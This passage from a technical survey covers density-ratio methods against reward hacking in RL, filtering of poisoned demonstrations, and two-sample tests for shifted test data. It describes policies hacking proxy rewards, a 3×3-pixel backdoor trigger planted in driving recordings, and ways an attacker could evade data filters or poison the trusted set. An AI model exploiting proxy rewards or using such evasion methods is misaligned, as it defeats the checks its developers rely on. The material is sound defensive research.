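| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
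| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The glucose results fit the theory best. Penalising differences in actions prevented the disastrous result of −599.0 but did not beat the reference policy at any of the 21 weights tried. The chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs reached −47.6, closing about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, penalising differences in states also helped when penalising differences in actions didn't, but the best result closed only about a fifth of the gap.

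In traffic, the state-only chi-squared penalty did worse than the action penalty (−2.18 against −1.29) and barely beat the reference policy. One possible reason is that both rewards there include the cars' acceleration, according to the simulator description in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). Acceleration is the action that the policy chooses, and the bound for states alone assumes that rewards don't depend on the action. The choice of weights may also have contributed. The next weight down from the best of the seven tried still led to hacking, so a better value may lie between the two. The state-only KL penalty had a good median, but its results varied so widely that at least one of the five runs must have done very badly.

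Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weight for each method using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The choice matters a lot. In glucose, the state-action chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy at three of the seven weights. At the largest weight, σ, which is the most the theory ever calls for, the median was −113.3, well below the reference policy. A policy that maximised the penalised objective at that weight could not do worse than the reference, so either training failed to find such a policy or the estimated ratios were wrong.

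### Why chat gains nothing from comparing states

The chat column has no results for states because, in the usual set-up, both policies visit each state equally often. The state is a prompt from a fixed dataset, the action is the whole response, and the episode then ends, so the policy has no influence over which prompts it receives. The density ratio for a prompt and response together equals the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that response. These probabilities can be computed directly from the models, so no classifier is needed.

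If each token (a word or part of a word) is treated as a separate action, the state is the text so far, and the two models reach different states. But only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the probability of reaching it is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a KL penalty on visited states and actions then equals the discounted sum of KL penalties on the next token. They expected the two kinds of penalty to differ for language models trained on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

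The choice of divergence still makes a difference in chat. Chi-squared gave a median true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL, and its results were more consistent. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model compare the trained models' responses with the reference model's. Models trained with chi-squared won 52% to 54% of the comparisons on every seed. With KL the median was similar, at 51.5%, but the model from one seed won only 12%, which is a clear case of hacking.

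### A classifier that had barely learned

Liu and colleagues plotted the loss of the classifier in ORPO's original code. In the traffic environment, it stayed near 1.4 throughout training. The loss is the sum of the average losses on the two classes, so a classifier that gives every pair a score of 0.5 has a loss of 2 × 0.693 = 1.39. So on average the classifier did no better than guessing, because it received too few updates in each round to learn more.

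A loss of 1.39 would also be correct for two policies that visit everything equally often. But when Liu and colleagues trained the classifier for 200 passes over the data in each round and retuned its learning rate, the loss in traffic fell from 1.4 to below 0.2. Some of that fall may be memorisation, since the loss was measured on the training data, and nearly perfect separation brings back the problem of policies that barely overlap. For a penalty, though, exaggerated ratios are probably less dangerous than ratios stuck near 1, because exaggerated ratios make the target policy too cautious.

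Because the classifier was undertrained, ORPO's policies spent time in state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited, where the penalty should have been prohibitive. A variant that differed only in training the classifier for longer spent much less time in those pairs and did better under worst-case rewards.

It is a little surprising that the original ORPO worked in traffic at all. The division by √χ² may have helped, because the estimate of χ² is small when every estimated ratio is close to 1, so dividing by its square root enlarges the penalty.

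Undertraining doesn't seem to have been a problem in the glucose and pandemic simulators, where longer training hardly lowered the loss and Liu and colleagues stopped it early. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that their classifier's log-odds in glucose closely matched the exact log ratio. Liu and colleagues found no unvisited pairs in either simulator. They caution that their classifier may still have been undertrained or may have missed rare events, and leave how to handle such events as an open problem.

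They also proved an error bound for the estimated ratio. With n samples and under certain assumptions, the average absolute error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

C × √(γ′ + √(log(M/δ)/n)),

where C, γ′ and M are constants. If γ′ is negligible, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The average is taken over the reference policy's visits, which makes the bound weakest where the penalty matters most. At a state where the reference policy spends 0.01% of its time, an estimate that is off by 100 adds only 0.01 to the average.

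### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues also changed the objective. Their *max-min* method considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. It trains the target policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Finding the worst reward for a given policy sounds hard, but they derived a formula for the result:

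worst-case true gain = rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²),

where G is the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations as before. For a given proxy reward, the worst-case true reward falls steadily as the density ratio rises. Where the reference policy never goes, it can be arbitrarily bad, so this method needs the same condition on visits as ORPO.

The max-min formula is at least as tight as ORPO's bound. For the target policy in the robot's building, it guarantees a true gain of 0.19, compared with 0.17 from ORPO's bound. For a policy that stays in the server room, ORPO's bound allows a loss of 6.12 standard deviations, while the formula allows 5.29. The actual loss is also 5.29, because the robot's true reward happens to be the worst possible one for that policy.

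In the five environments, the max-min policies had the best worst-case rewards, as expected, since they were trained for it. On the actual true reward, they were competitive with ORPO but had no clear advantage. A broader test evaluated the same policies, without retraining, in the traffic and pandemic simulators on 1,000 possible true rewards drawn at each of several correlation levels. The max-min policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. ORPO with the longer-trained classifier had lower variance than the original ORPO in both simulators.

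A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This rules out bizarre worst cases, and the weights in the worst-case reward show which features a policy is most likely to neglect. The advantage shrank when the true reward included features the designer had left out.

Both versions need a fixed proxy, a reference policy and a value of r before training starts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward, which was 0.3 in traffic and 0.9 in glucose. Unlike ORPO's choice of weight, this doesn't require knowing the true reward. But each value of r defines a different set of possible rewards, so it is unclear which worst case a designer should care about. Liu and colleagues also expect the policy to perform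 poorly if the proxy has little to do with the true goal, however robust the training is.

### Is there a penalty weight that works?

Better classifiers and tighter bounds don't help if the penalty can't separate good behaviour from hacking. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether it can by comparing three policies in each of four gridworlds. The *frozen* policy learned in a safe version of the world, where it couldn't hack, and then stopped learning. The *hacking* policy trained in the full world on the observed reward, and the *intended* policy trained there on the true reward. The researchers used the frozen policy as the reference and checked whether any penalty weight λ above zero would rank the intended policy above the other two.

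Write J for a policy's average training reward and D for its divergence from the frozen policy, with subscripts F, H and I for frozen, hacking and intended. The intended policy beats the frozen one if

λ < (J_I − J_F)/D_I,

and it beats the hacking policy if

λ(D_H − D_I) > J_H − J_I.

The penalty weight must therefore be small enough to let the intended policy depart from the reference policy, and large enough to cancel the extra reward from hacking. No weight works if the hacking policy gets more training reward than the intended policy and departs no further from the reference.

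Suppose the robot's intended behaviour is to stay in the storeroom, where the true reward is highest, and the hacking policy stays in the server room. Any weight between 0.13 and 0.39 ranks the policies correctly with √χ² divergence, but KL requires a weight between 0.62 and 0.65. If the reference policy visited the storeroom as rarely as the server room, both policies would diverge from it equally, and no weight would rank them correctly with either divergence.

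Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten random seeds. Their agents learn a value for each action instead of a probability, so the researchers converted the values into probabilities in two ways. A softmax gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities, while an epsilon-greedy rule takes the highest-valued action 95% of the time and picks at random otherwise. The table shows the share of seeds for which at least one weight worked.

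| Conversion and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no penalty weight worked for any seed. Results in the other worlds depended heavily on how the values were converted into probabilities. Even the successful results came from a test that favoured the penalty, because each seed could use a different weight.

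Classifier error probably doesn't explain these failures. Opryshko and colleagues estimated the visiting frequencies from 1,000 rollouts and mention no classifier. They most likely counted visits, since the worlds are so small, but they don't say so. Counting can also introduce errors, especially for chi-squared. A single visit to a cell that the frozen policy never entered in 1,000 rollouts makes the estimate infinite unless it is corrected.

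The test is also stricter than ORPO's guarantee. It checks whether the intended policy scores higher on the objective than two particular alternatives, but Opryshko and colleagues didn't train a policy on the objective. Some other policy could score higher than all three and still improve on the frozen one. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that the result won't be worse than the reference policy, and their theory allows for cases where the penalty blocks a real improvement.

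The quality of the reference policy may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. ORPO did very well in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato world, but their reference policy there had trained on the true reward and then taken 10% of its actions at random. It already visited nearly every state that a good policy visits. Opryshko and colleagues' frozen policy had learned in a different version of the world and transferred imperfectly. A designer who has only a mediocre reference policy is closer to Opryshko and colleagues' situation.

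Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs neither a reference policy nor a state classifier. Whenever the agent receives an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual in the robot tasks.

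The method depends on starting with data that contain no hacking. With such data, a policy trained on a fixed model of the early rewards matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection may come from the data. The method also can't reject a hack that the agent's reward estimate already favours. In Tomato Watering, where stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the scoring used a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes were actually watered.

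## Filtering poisoned demonstrations

A policy that learns from recordings can copy bad behaviour that someone has put into them, even though it has no reward to hack. If the developers have a small set of recordings they trust, a density-ratio classifier can help them filter out such *poisoned* data.

### How bad recordings damage a cloned policy

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to repeat the actions in recorded demonstrations. It minimises the average of

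−log π(a|s)

over the recorded state-action pairs, where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. At any one state, the loss is lowest when these probabilities match the shares of the actions recorded there. If 20% of the recordings at a doorway steer the robot into the wall, the best-fitting policy also does so 20% of the time. With the same share of bad actions everywhere, the chance of ten steps without a mistake is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A mistake can also take the robot to places that no demonstration covers, where it has nothing to copy.

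In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) replaced up to 20% of the recorded actions for four simulated walking robots with extreme values, and the cloned policies' rewards fell drastically. With 15% of actions corrupted, plain cloning stayed below expert level even when the recordings grew from 5,000 steps to 80,000.

The method needs no trusted data. It splits the recordings into small random batches, computes how much worse the policy fits each batch than a rival policy does, and trains both on the batch with the median difference. If 10% of the pairs are corrupted, 73% of batches of three contain no corrupted pair, so the median batch is usually a fair sample of the good data. The resulting policies did nearly as well as ones cloned from clean demonstrations. But the method works only if less than half of the data is corrupted.

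### Weighting each run by its density ratio

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use a small verified clean set, so in principle their method can work even when most of the other data are poisoned. Their classifier compares whole runs rather than single states:

1. Train the classifier to tell runs in the clean set (label 1) from runs in the large untrusted set (label 0), using equal numbers of each.
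2. Convert the score D of each untrusted run into the ratio D/(1 − D).
3. Clip the ratio, so that nothing is below 0.001 or above 2, and freeze the result as the run's weight.
4. Clone the untrusted runs, multiplying each run's loss by its weight.

The clean set only determines the weights, and the policy doesn't train on it.

Suppose a share c of the untrusted runs is clean. The ratio for a run τ is then

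r(τ) = p_clean(τ) / (c × p_clean(τ) + (1 − c) × p_bad(τ)).

If clean and poisoned runs never look alike, every clean run has a ratio of 1/c and every poisoned run a ratio of 0. Clean runs get a weight of 1.25 if 80% of the untrusted set is clean, and 5 if 20% is. The classifier's ideal score for a clean run is 1/(1 + c), which is only 0.56 in the 80% case because clean runs in the untrusted set look just like those in the clean set.

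When clean and poisoned runs overlap, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an untrusted run is clean as c times r, so the weights are proportional to that probability. With exact ratios, the weighted loss equals the average loss on clean data whatever the poisoned runs look like, since p × p_clean/p is p_clean. A poisoned run that could just as easily have been a clean one keeps some weight, but copying it does no harm. The danger comes from poisoned runs that differ from clean ones in ways the classifier misses.

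### What clipping costs

The upper limit on weights protects against overconfident scores. Without it, a run that scores 0.999 would get a weight of 999, and a handful of such runs could dominate training. If the limit is 2 and 3% of the runs are poisoned, the poisoned runs account for only about 6% of the total weight, even when they all get the maximum and clean runs get about 1.

The limit starts to affect correct ratios once less than half of the untrusted data is clean. This is harmless if the classifier separates the runs perfectly, because every clean run then gets a weight of 2 instead of, say, 5, and multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which policy fits best.

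Clipping does matter if some clean runs are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 20 of 100 runs are clean. Ten of them are unmistakable, but the classifier cannot distinguish the other ten from 15 of the poisoned runs. The remaining 65 are obviously poisoned. The unmistakable runs should get a weight of 5 each and the 25 ambiguous ones 2 each, so poisoned runs get 30 of the 100 units of weight. Clipping reduces the weight of each unmistakable run to 2, which raises the poisoned runs' share from 30% to 43%. The lower limit of 0.001 hardly matters, since the 65 obviously poisoned runs get a combined weight of 0.065.

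### Soft weights or a hard threshold?

A hard filter keeps runs above a threshold at full weight and discards the rest. In the same example, a strict threshold keeps only the ten unmistakably good runs, which removes all the poison but loses half of the good demonstrations. A lenient threshold also keeps the ambiguous runs, so 15 of the 35 runs it keeps are poisoned. This is 43%, the same share as with soft weighting, because clipping gave all 35 runs equal soft weights.

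When most of the data are good, small scoring errors do less harm with soft weights than with a hard filter. With 95% clean data, a clean run's ideal score is 0.513. If an error lowers it to 0.49, the run's weight falls only from 1.05 to 0.96, but a threshold at 0.5 would discard the run. A hard filter is safer when a small amount of poison is enough to do damage, because soft weights leave some of it in.

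A hard filter can also work on parts of runs. *Divide and Repair* (2023) uses a classifier to accept or reject stretches of a demonstration, based on visiting frequencies and the geometric distance between paths, so that the rest of a run can be kept when one stretch has been altered.

The closest earlier method comes from *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to learn from mediocre demonstrations rather than remove poisoned ones. It weights single state-action pairs. It keeps the score D between 0.1 and 0.9 and gives each untrusted pair a weight of 1/(1 − D), so the worst pairs still get a ninth of the weight of the best. In Pandian and Baheri's method, the worst runs can get as little as a two-thousandth of the weight of the best.

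### How well it worked

Pandian and Baheri tested their method on recordings of four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) from D4RL, a standard collection. They poisoned 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the runs in one of four ways:

- Action poisoning added noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical range of actions.
- State poisoning added noise of 0.05 times each measurement's standard deviation.
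- Transition poisoning shuffled the recorded next states in the later part of a run.
- Reward poisoning turned positive rewards negative.

The clean set held 20% of the expert runs. The baselines were plain cloning and two methods, BCQ and BRAC, that learn from recorded rewards while staying close to the recorded actions.

Weighted cloning kept over 80% of its return on clean data when up to 60% of the data was poisoned, regardless of the type of poison. Plain cloning lost roughly 0.8% of its return for every 1% of poison, so it kept about half at 60%. Weighted cloning beat the best baseline in 93% of the combinations, by an average of 122% under action poisoning. It did 3% to 7% worse than that baseline in Ant and HalfCheetah with low levels of state poisoning.

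Some of the results are hard to explain. When every HalfCheetah run had poisoned actions, weighted cloning earned over 10,000 and plain cloning about 2,500, even though there were no clean runs to favour. If the classifier rejects everything, all the weights are 0.001 and the method reduces to plain cloning. The cloning loss also contains neither rewards nor next states, so poisoning either one shouldn't affect plain cloning. It still lost 40% to 50% of its return when every run had shuffled transitions, perhaps because the shuffled states also served as inputs at later steps. The results for action and state poisoning at moderate rates are therefore the most informative.

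Pandian and Baheri also left out an important baseline, a policy trained on the clean set alone. That set contains 20% of the expert runs, which may be plenty for training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, plain cloning reached expert level with very few clean steps.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Pandian and Baheri proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted loss of every policy differs from its loss on clean data by no more than

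2CR + BC√(2 log(2/δ)/N) + B(1 + C)²e + Bk.

Here C is the upper limit on weights, N is the number of untrusted runs, R measures how flexible the policies are, e is the classifier's average error in the score, and k is the average change that clipping makes to the true ratio. The proof assumes that the loss on any run lies between 0 and B, and that every possible clean run could also occur in the untrusted set.

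The classifier's error matters most. With C = 2, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.17B, while an average score error of only 0.05 adds 0.45B, nearly half of the largest possible loss.

The paper describes the bound as independent of the poisoning rate if C is at least 1/c, which makes k negligible. Setting the limit C to 2 satisfies this condition only up to 50% poison. At 80%, C has to be 5, which raises (1 + C)² from 9 to 36, and at 100% no limit is high enough. The size of the clean set affects the bound only through e, so the theorem doesn't show how many clean runs are enough. The theorem also concerns how well the policy imitates, not how much reward it earns.

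### A clean set that is too small or too narrow

The experiments varied the type and rate of poisoning, but not the size or breadth of the clean set. With very few clean runs, a flexible classifier can memorise them and score everything else near 0, including the good runs in the untrusted set. All the weights then drop to 0.001, and training becomes plain cloning without any warning. Checking that the unclipped weights average about 1 can catch this. Drawing equal numbers from each set doesn't prevent memorisation, because it only repeats the same few clean runs. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) also warns that a severe imbalance between the two sets tends to bias the classifier's decision boundary.

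Xu and colleagues varied the size of the clean set. They took ten expert runs, put some in the clean set, and hid the rest among 1,000 runs of random behaviour. Their scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Clean runs | Training data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Clean set only | 74.8 | 24.8 | 93.9 | 72.7 |
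| 7 | Both sets, weighted | 87.2 | 43.9 | 106.3 | 91.3 |
| 4 | Clean set only | 75.9 | 6.1 | 87.6 | 63.1 |
| 4 | Both sets, weighted | 87.4 | 21.3 | 105.8 | 83.4 |
| 1 | Clean set only | 24.2 | 1.3 | 45.8 | 11.1 |
| 1 | Both sets, weighted | 86.7 | 3.4 | 90.1 | 25.7 |

A single clean run was enough for Hopper but far too little for HalfCheetah and Ant. The filter would probably perform worse against attackers, because carefully designed poisoned demonstrations are harder to recognise than random behaviour.

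A narrow clean set causes a different problem. Suppose a good driver makes some emergency manoeuvre in 1% of runs. A clean set of 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 runs. If the manoeuvre is missing, the classifier may give every correct example of it in the untrusted set a weight near zero. Pandian and Baheri suggest taking clean runs from commissioning or supervised operation, which probably cover fewer situations than everyday use.

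Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, show how much this can lower performance. With one expert run and 1,000 poor ones in a medium-sized maze, Xu and colleagues' method scored 0.2, a method that weights by density ratio scored 6.4, and Yue and colleagues' own method scored 64.6. Their method trains a classifier on states alone and applies a hard threshold to find states that the expert also visits. It then keeps the steps that led up to those states, even if they look nothing like the expert's. This teaches the policy how to get back to states the expert visits, and the method scored best on 20 of 21 tasks. However, it was not designed to filter out poisoned demonstrations, and it would keep a harmful detour that soon returned to a state the expert visits.

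### Poison that resembles clean data

Many data filters assume that poison lies far from clean data, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out. Most of Pandian and Baheri's poison fits that assumption. Their state noise is small, but it affects every step, so evidence of it accumulates over a run.

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes a much less noticeable attack. The attacker adds a red patch of 3 × 3 pixels to some images in recordings of a car-racing game, choosing only images where the recorded action was to accelerate and leaving every action correct. With 2.3% of all images altered, the cloned policy accelerated in 96% of cases when the patch appeared, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch it drove normally, with an average reward of 839 against 841 for the clean policy.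 Testing the policy in a clean environment, as Pandian and Baheri did, would not reveal this backdoor.

Weighting whole runs is a poor defence against this attack. If the attacker scatters the altered images evenly over runs of 1,000 steps, every run contains about 23 of them, so there are no clean runs to weight more heavily. A classifier that scored single images might do better, since a model can easily spot the patch once it has been trained to detect it. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with robot arms. Its poisoned demonstrations add a physical trigger away from the task and change only one segment of the motion.

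### An attacker who knows the filter

Pandian and Baheri fixed their poison in advance and did not design it to get past the classifier. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed that such tests can overstate how well a filter works. The five common filters they tried stopped existing attacks but not new ones designed to evade them. With these new attacks, adding 3% poison raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

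These attacks used two methods. The first placed poisoned points close together so that filters that search for isolated points would accept them. This shouldn't work against a density-ratio classifier, because the cluster would be missing from the clean set. The second searched for the most damaging points that the filter would still accept. This could also work against a density-ratio classifier, since an attacker with similar clean data could train a copy of it and submit only runs that score well.

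The attacker could also try to get poison into the clean set. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found many leading defences sensitive to how clean their trusted data are. Density-ratio weighting would be too, because it gives poison the same share of the weighted data as it has in the clean set. If 20% of the untrusted runs and 2% of the supposedly clean runs contain the same poison, poisoned runs get a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 and clean runs 0.98/0.80 = 1.225, so poison makes up 2% of the weighted data. In Kalra and colleagues' attack, 2.3% was enough for almost complete control.

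## Checking whether test data cover the situations that matter

The density ratios that Pandian and Baheri used to weight training data can also correct test results. Suppose the delivery robot's developers know how often it bumps into things under the reference policy and want to estimate the rate under the target policy. Under either policy, it bumps into something in 1% of steps in the lobby and the corridor, 2% in the office, 5% in the storeroom and 20% in the server room. The overall rate is 1.3% under the reference policy and 2.55% under the target policy, because the target policy spends more time in the riskier rooms.

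If we weight each recorded reference step by the ratio p/q, the average rises to the correct 2.55%. This works only if the reference policy has visited every region that the target policy visits, and the chance of a bump in each region is the same under both policies. Even then, the estimate can be unreliable, because only about 50 of 10,000 reference steps are in the server room, yet they contribute 1 of the 2.55 percentage points.

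Test data can also become unrepresentative when the environment changes but the policy does not. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from the case where the environment stays the same but the policy moves into poorly covered parts of it. The recorded data may look similar in both cases, and they leave identifying the cause from data alone as an open problem. They also warn that good results under one kind of change are not evidence about another. In their gridworld experiments, the ranking of three learning algorithms depended on what had changed.

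### Testing whether two samples differ

A *classifier two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a version in which we train a classifier to tell the two samples apart and measure its accuracy on held-out data. If the distributions are identical, the classifier can only guess, so the number of correct answers among n test points is distributed like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. Accuracy then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 test points, it would exceed 52.6% by chance about 5% of the time.

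If the classifier's true accuracy is 53%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a 60% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 test points and 98% with 4,000. But setting aside more data for testing leaves less for training, and a poorly trained classifier may not reach 53%. The formula also assumes that test points are independent, but neighbouring steps of a run depend on each other.

Accuracy also measures the size of the difference. For the best possible classifier on balanced data, twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds one half equals the *total variation distance*, which is one minus the overlap defined earlier. The best accuracy for the robot's two policies is 60%, so the distance is 0.20. A real classifier may miss some differences, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance.

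To find where the samples differ, which the methods above do not show, Kim, Lee and Lei (2018) test individual points in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*. On balanced data, they measure how far the score at each point is from 0.5 and compare this with the distances they get after shuffling the labels and refitting the model. A correction for the number of points tested limits false findings. Using the scores also keeps information that accuracy discards, since accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether its score was 0.51 or 0.99. They applied the method to seven measurements of galaxy shape and mapped the shapes typical of galaxies that form many stars and of those that form few.

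### Road tests of self-driving cars

Developers compare versions of driving software by their results on the road, but one version may have been driven in harder traffic than another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) want to measure how much the traffic differed and adjust for it. Their paper, *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, combines a global test with a local one.

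In this classifier, observed scenarios take the place of the reference policy's states, and scenarios from the target conditions take the place of the target policy's. Each scenario is a recording of 10 to 15 seconds covering the car, the road and up to 128 other road users. A neural network compresses the recording into 64 numbers, called an *embedding*, which the classifier takes as input. Both sides of every comparison use the same software version and differ only in period or region. The main dataset has about 177,000 scenarios in which another vehicle cuts in.

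The global test comes first. To allow for sampling noise, Lu and colleagues use the lower end of a confidence interval for the accuracy, and distinguish three regimes:

| Lower limit on accuracy | Interpretation | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 51% | No detectable shift | Stop |
| 51% to 60% | Moderate shift | Search for the regions that differ |
| Above 60% | Differences almost everywhere | Report a global shift and stop |

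With about 20,000 test scenarios, sampling noise is a little over half a percentage point, so Lu and colleagues treat 51% as the smallest shift worth investigating. They set the upper limit at around 60% because, in their experience, most neighbourhoods were out of balance at that level and a local search gave diffuse regions that were hard to interpret.

These limits don't suit every problem. The robot's two policies are right at the upper limit, but a map of its five regions would be easy to read. The lower limit is more dangerous. Suppose 1.5% of the target scenarios involve a type of junction absent from the observed data, and the other scenarios occur in the same proportions in both datasets. A classifier could then reach at most 50.75% accuracy, so the procedure would report no detectable shift, even if the car crashed at every such junction.

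### Finding the regions that differ

When the shift is moderate, the local search works like this:

1. For each scenario, find the k scenarios with the most similar embeddings and average their classifier scores. The average should be close to 0.5 if the two datasets match there.
2. Count how many of these neighbours come from the target data, and calculate how often a fair coin would give a count at least that uneven.
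3. Set aside neighbourhoods with almost no scenarios from one of the datasets, and correct the remaining results for the number of tests.
4. Rank the significant neighbourhoods by how far their average log-odds are from zero. Keep the strongest, and drop any that lie too close to one already chosen.

If 65 of 100 neighbours come from the target data, the probability of a split at least this uneven in 100 fair coin tosses is 0.35%. That seems convincing for one neighbourhood, but about 35 of 10,000 balanced neighbourhoods would be this uneven by chance. Lu and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the neighbourhoods reported.

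The neighbourhoods in step 3 that contain almost no observed scenarios most need new tests, so they are worth listing separately.

To correct a test result, Lu and colleagues give each scenario in a chosen region a weight equal to the region's share of the target data divided by its share of the observed data, up to a cap. All other scenarios get a weight of 1. Reweighting removes bias but usually adds variance, because a few scenarios count for more. Lu and colleagues proved that, for exact ratios and a large sample of size n, it reduces the total error when

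bias² > (variance with weights − variance without) / n.

In the robot example, using the reference policy's bump rate gives a bias of 1.24 percentage points. Weighting removes this bias but raises the variance per step from 0.013 to 0.126, so the weighted estimate has a lower mean squared error only with more than about 740 independent steps.

### What the road tests found

On artificial data, the classifier's accuracy was 49.9% for identical samples, 53.1% for a local difference and 64.9% for a large overall difference, so the procedure sorted all three cases correctly. The p-value from shuffled labels couldn't distinguish the last two, because both had 0.012, the smallest value that 80 shuffles can produce. For the local difference, weighting reduced the error in a test metric by 71%.

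On road data, the classifier's accuracy averaged 53.3% when telling apart different weeks in one region and 66.5% when telling apart different regions in the same week. The accuracy for weeks was low enough for a local search, which found U-turns after a change of test route, cut-ins by large vehicles, and roadworks that made the car slow down.

The test metric was the share of scenarios with an uncomfortable ride. After weighting, data from the first period predicted the rates in two later periods with errors of 0.96% and 0.50%. The error may have been small even without weighting. In one comparison between weeks, the rates were 6.24% and 6.08%, so an unweighted estimate would have had a relative error of less than 3%.

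A broader test used 13 kinds of scenario and about 90,000 scenarios a day. The event rate was 1.100% on the first day, 1.149% on the second and 1.176% on the third. Weighting the first day's data gave estimates of 1.141% and 1.165% for the second and third days, which reduced the errors from 4.2% and 6.5% to 0.6% and 1.0%. However, a day with roughly 1,000 events has a sampling error of about 3%, so the differences between the days could be chance, and the two close matches are encouraging but weak evidence for the correction.

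### From scenarios to policies

Both tests would work unchanged on states from two policies, but correcting results would be harder. The weights give a valid correction only if similar scenarios have the same chance of a bad outcome in both datasets. Two policies can act differently in the same state, so one may hit the storeroom shelves more often than the other. Including the action in the classifier's input helps if the outcome depends only on the current state and action.

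The same difficulty affects the comparison of software versions that motivated the driving study. The recordings include the car's own movements, so new software would change the scenarios as well as the results. Lu and colleagues used a fixed version in their experiments, so we can't tell from them whether the method would separate the two effects.

### Effective sample size

The weights themselves contain a warning about thin coverage. The *effective sample size* (ESS) is the number of samples drawn directly from the target distribution that would give as precise an estimate as the weighted data. The usual approximation is

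ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

Ten samples with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, the ESS is 100²/(9 + 91²) = 10,000/8,290, or about 1.2. The tenth sample has 91% of the total weight, so the weighted average is close to that sample's value. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares the problem to an opinion poll in which some people's votes count far more than others'. Capping the weight at 20 raises the ESS only to 2.1 and biases the estimate.

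Old data are therefore hard to reuse when the classifier is very confident. Suppose half of a new policy's states score 0.99, which implies a ratio of 99. Those states make up only 0.5% of the old policy's data but carry half of the estimate's weight. The ESS is then about 2% of the sample, even if the two policies overlap well on the other states.

When the ratios are exact, the effective sample size (ESS) is roughly the sample size divided by 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used as a penalty. The robot's χ² is 0.75, so 10,000 independent reference steps have an ESS of about 5,700.

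This number can mislead. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to work by Kong in 1992 and show that it rests on several rough approximations. It doesn't depend on what we want to measure. For the bump rate, the 10,000 steps are worth only about 2,000 steps of the target policy, because the estimate depends heavily on the few steps in the server room. The formula also uses only the samples we have, so if the recordings contained no server-room steps, the ESS would rise to about 7,300 even though the data would be worse.

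### Choosing between advertising policies

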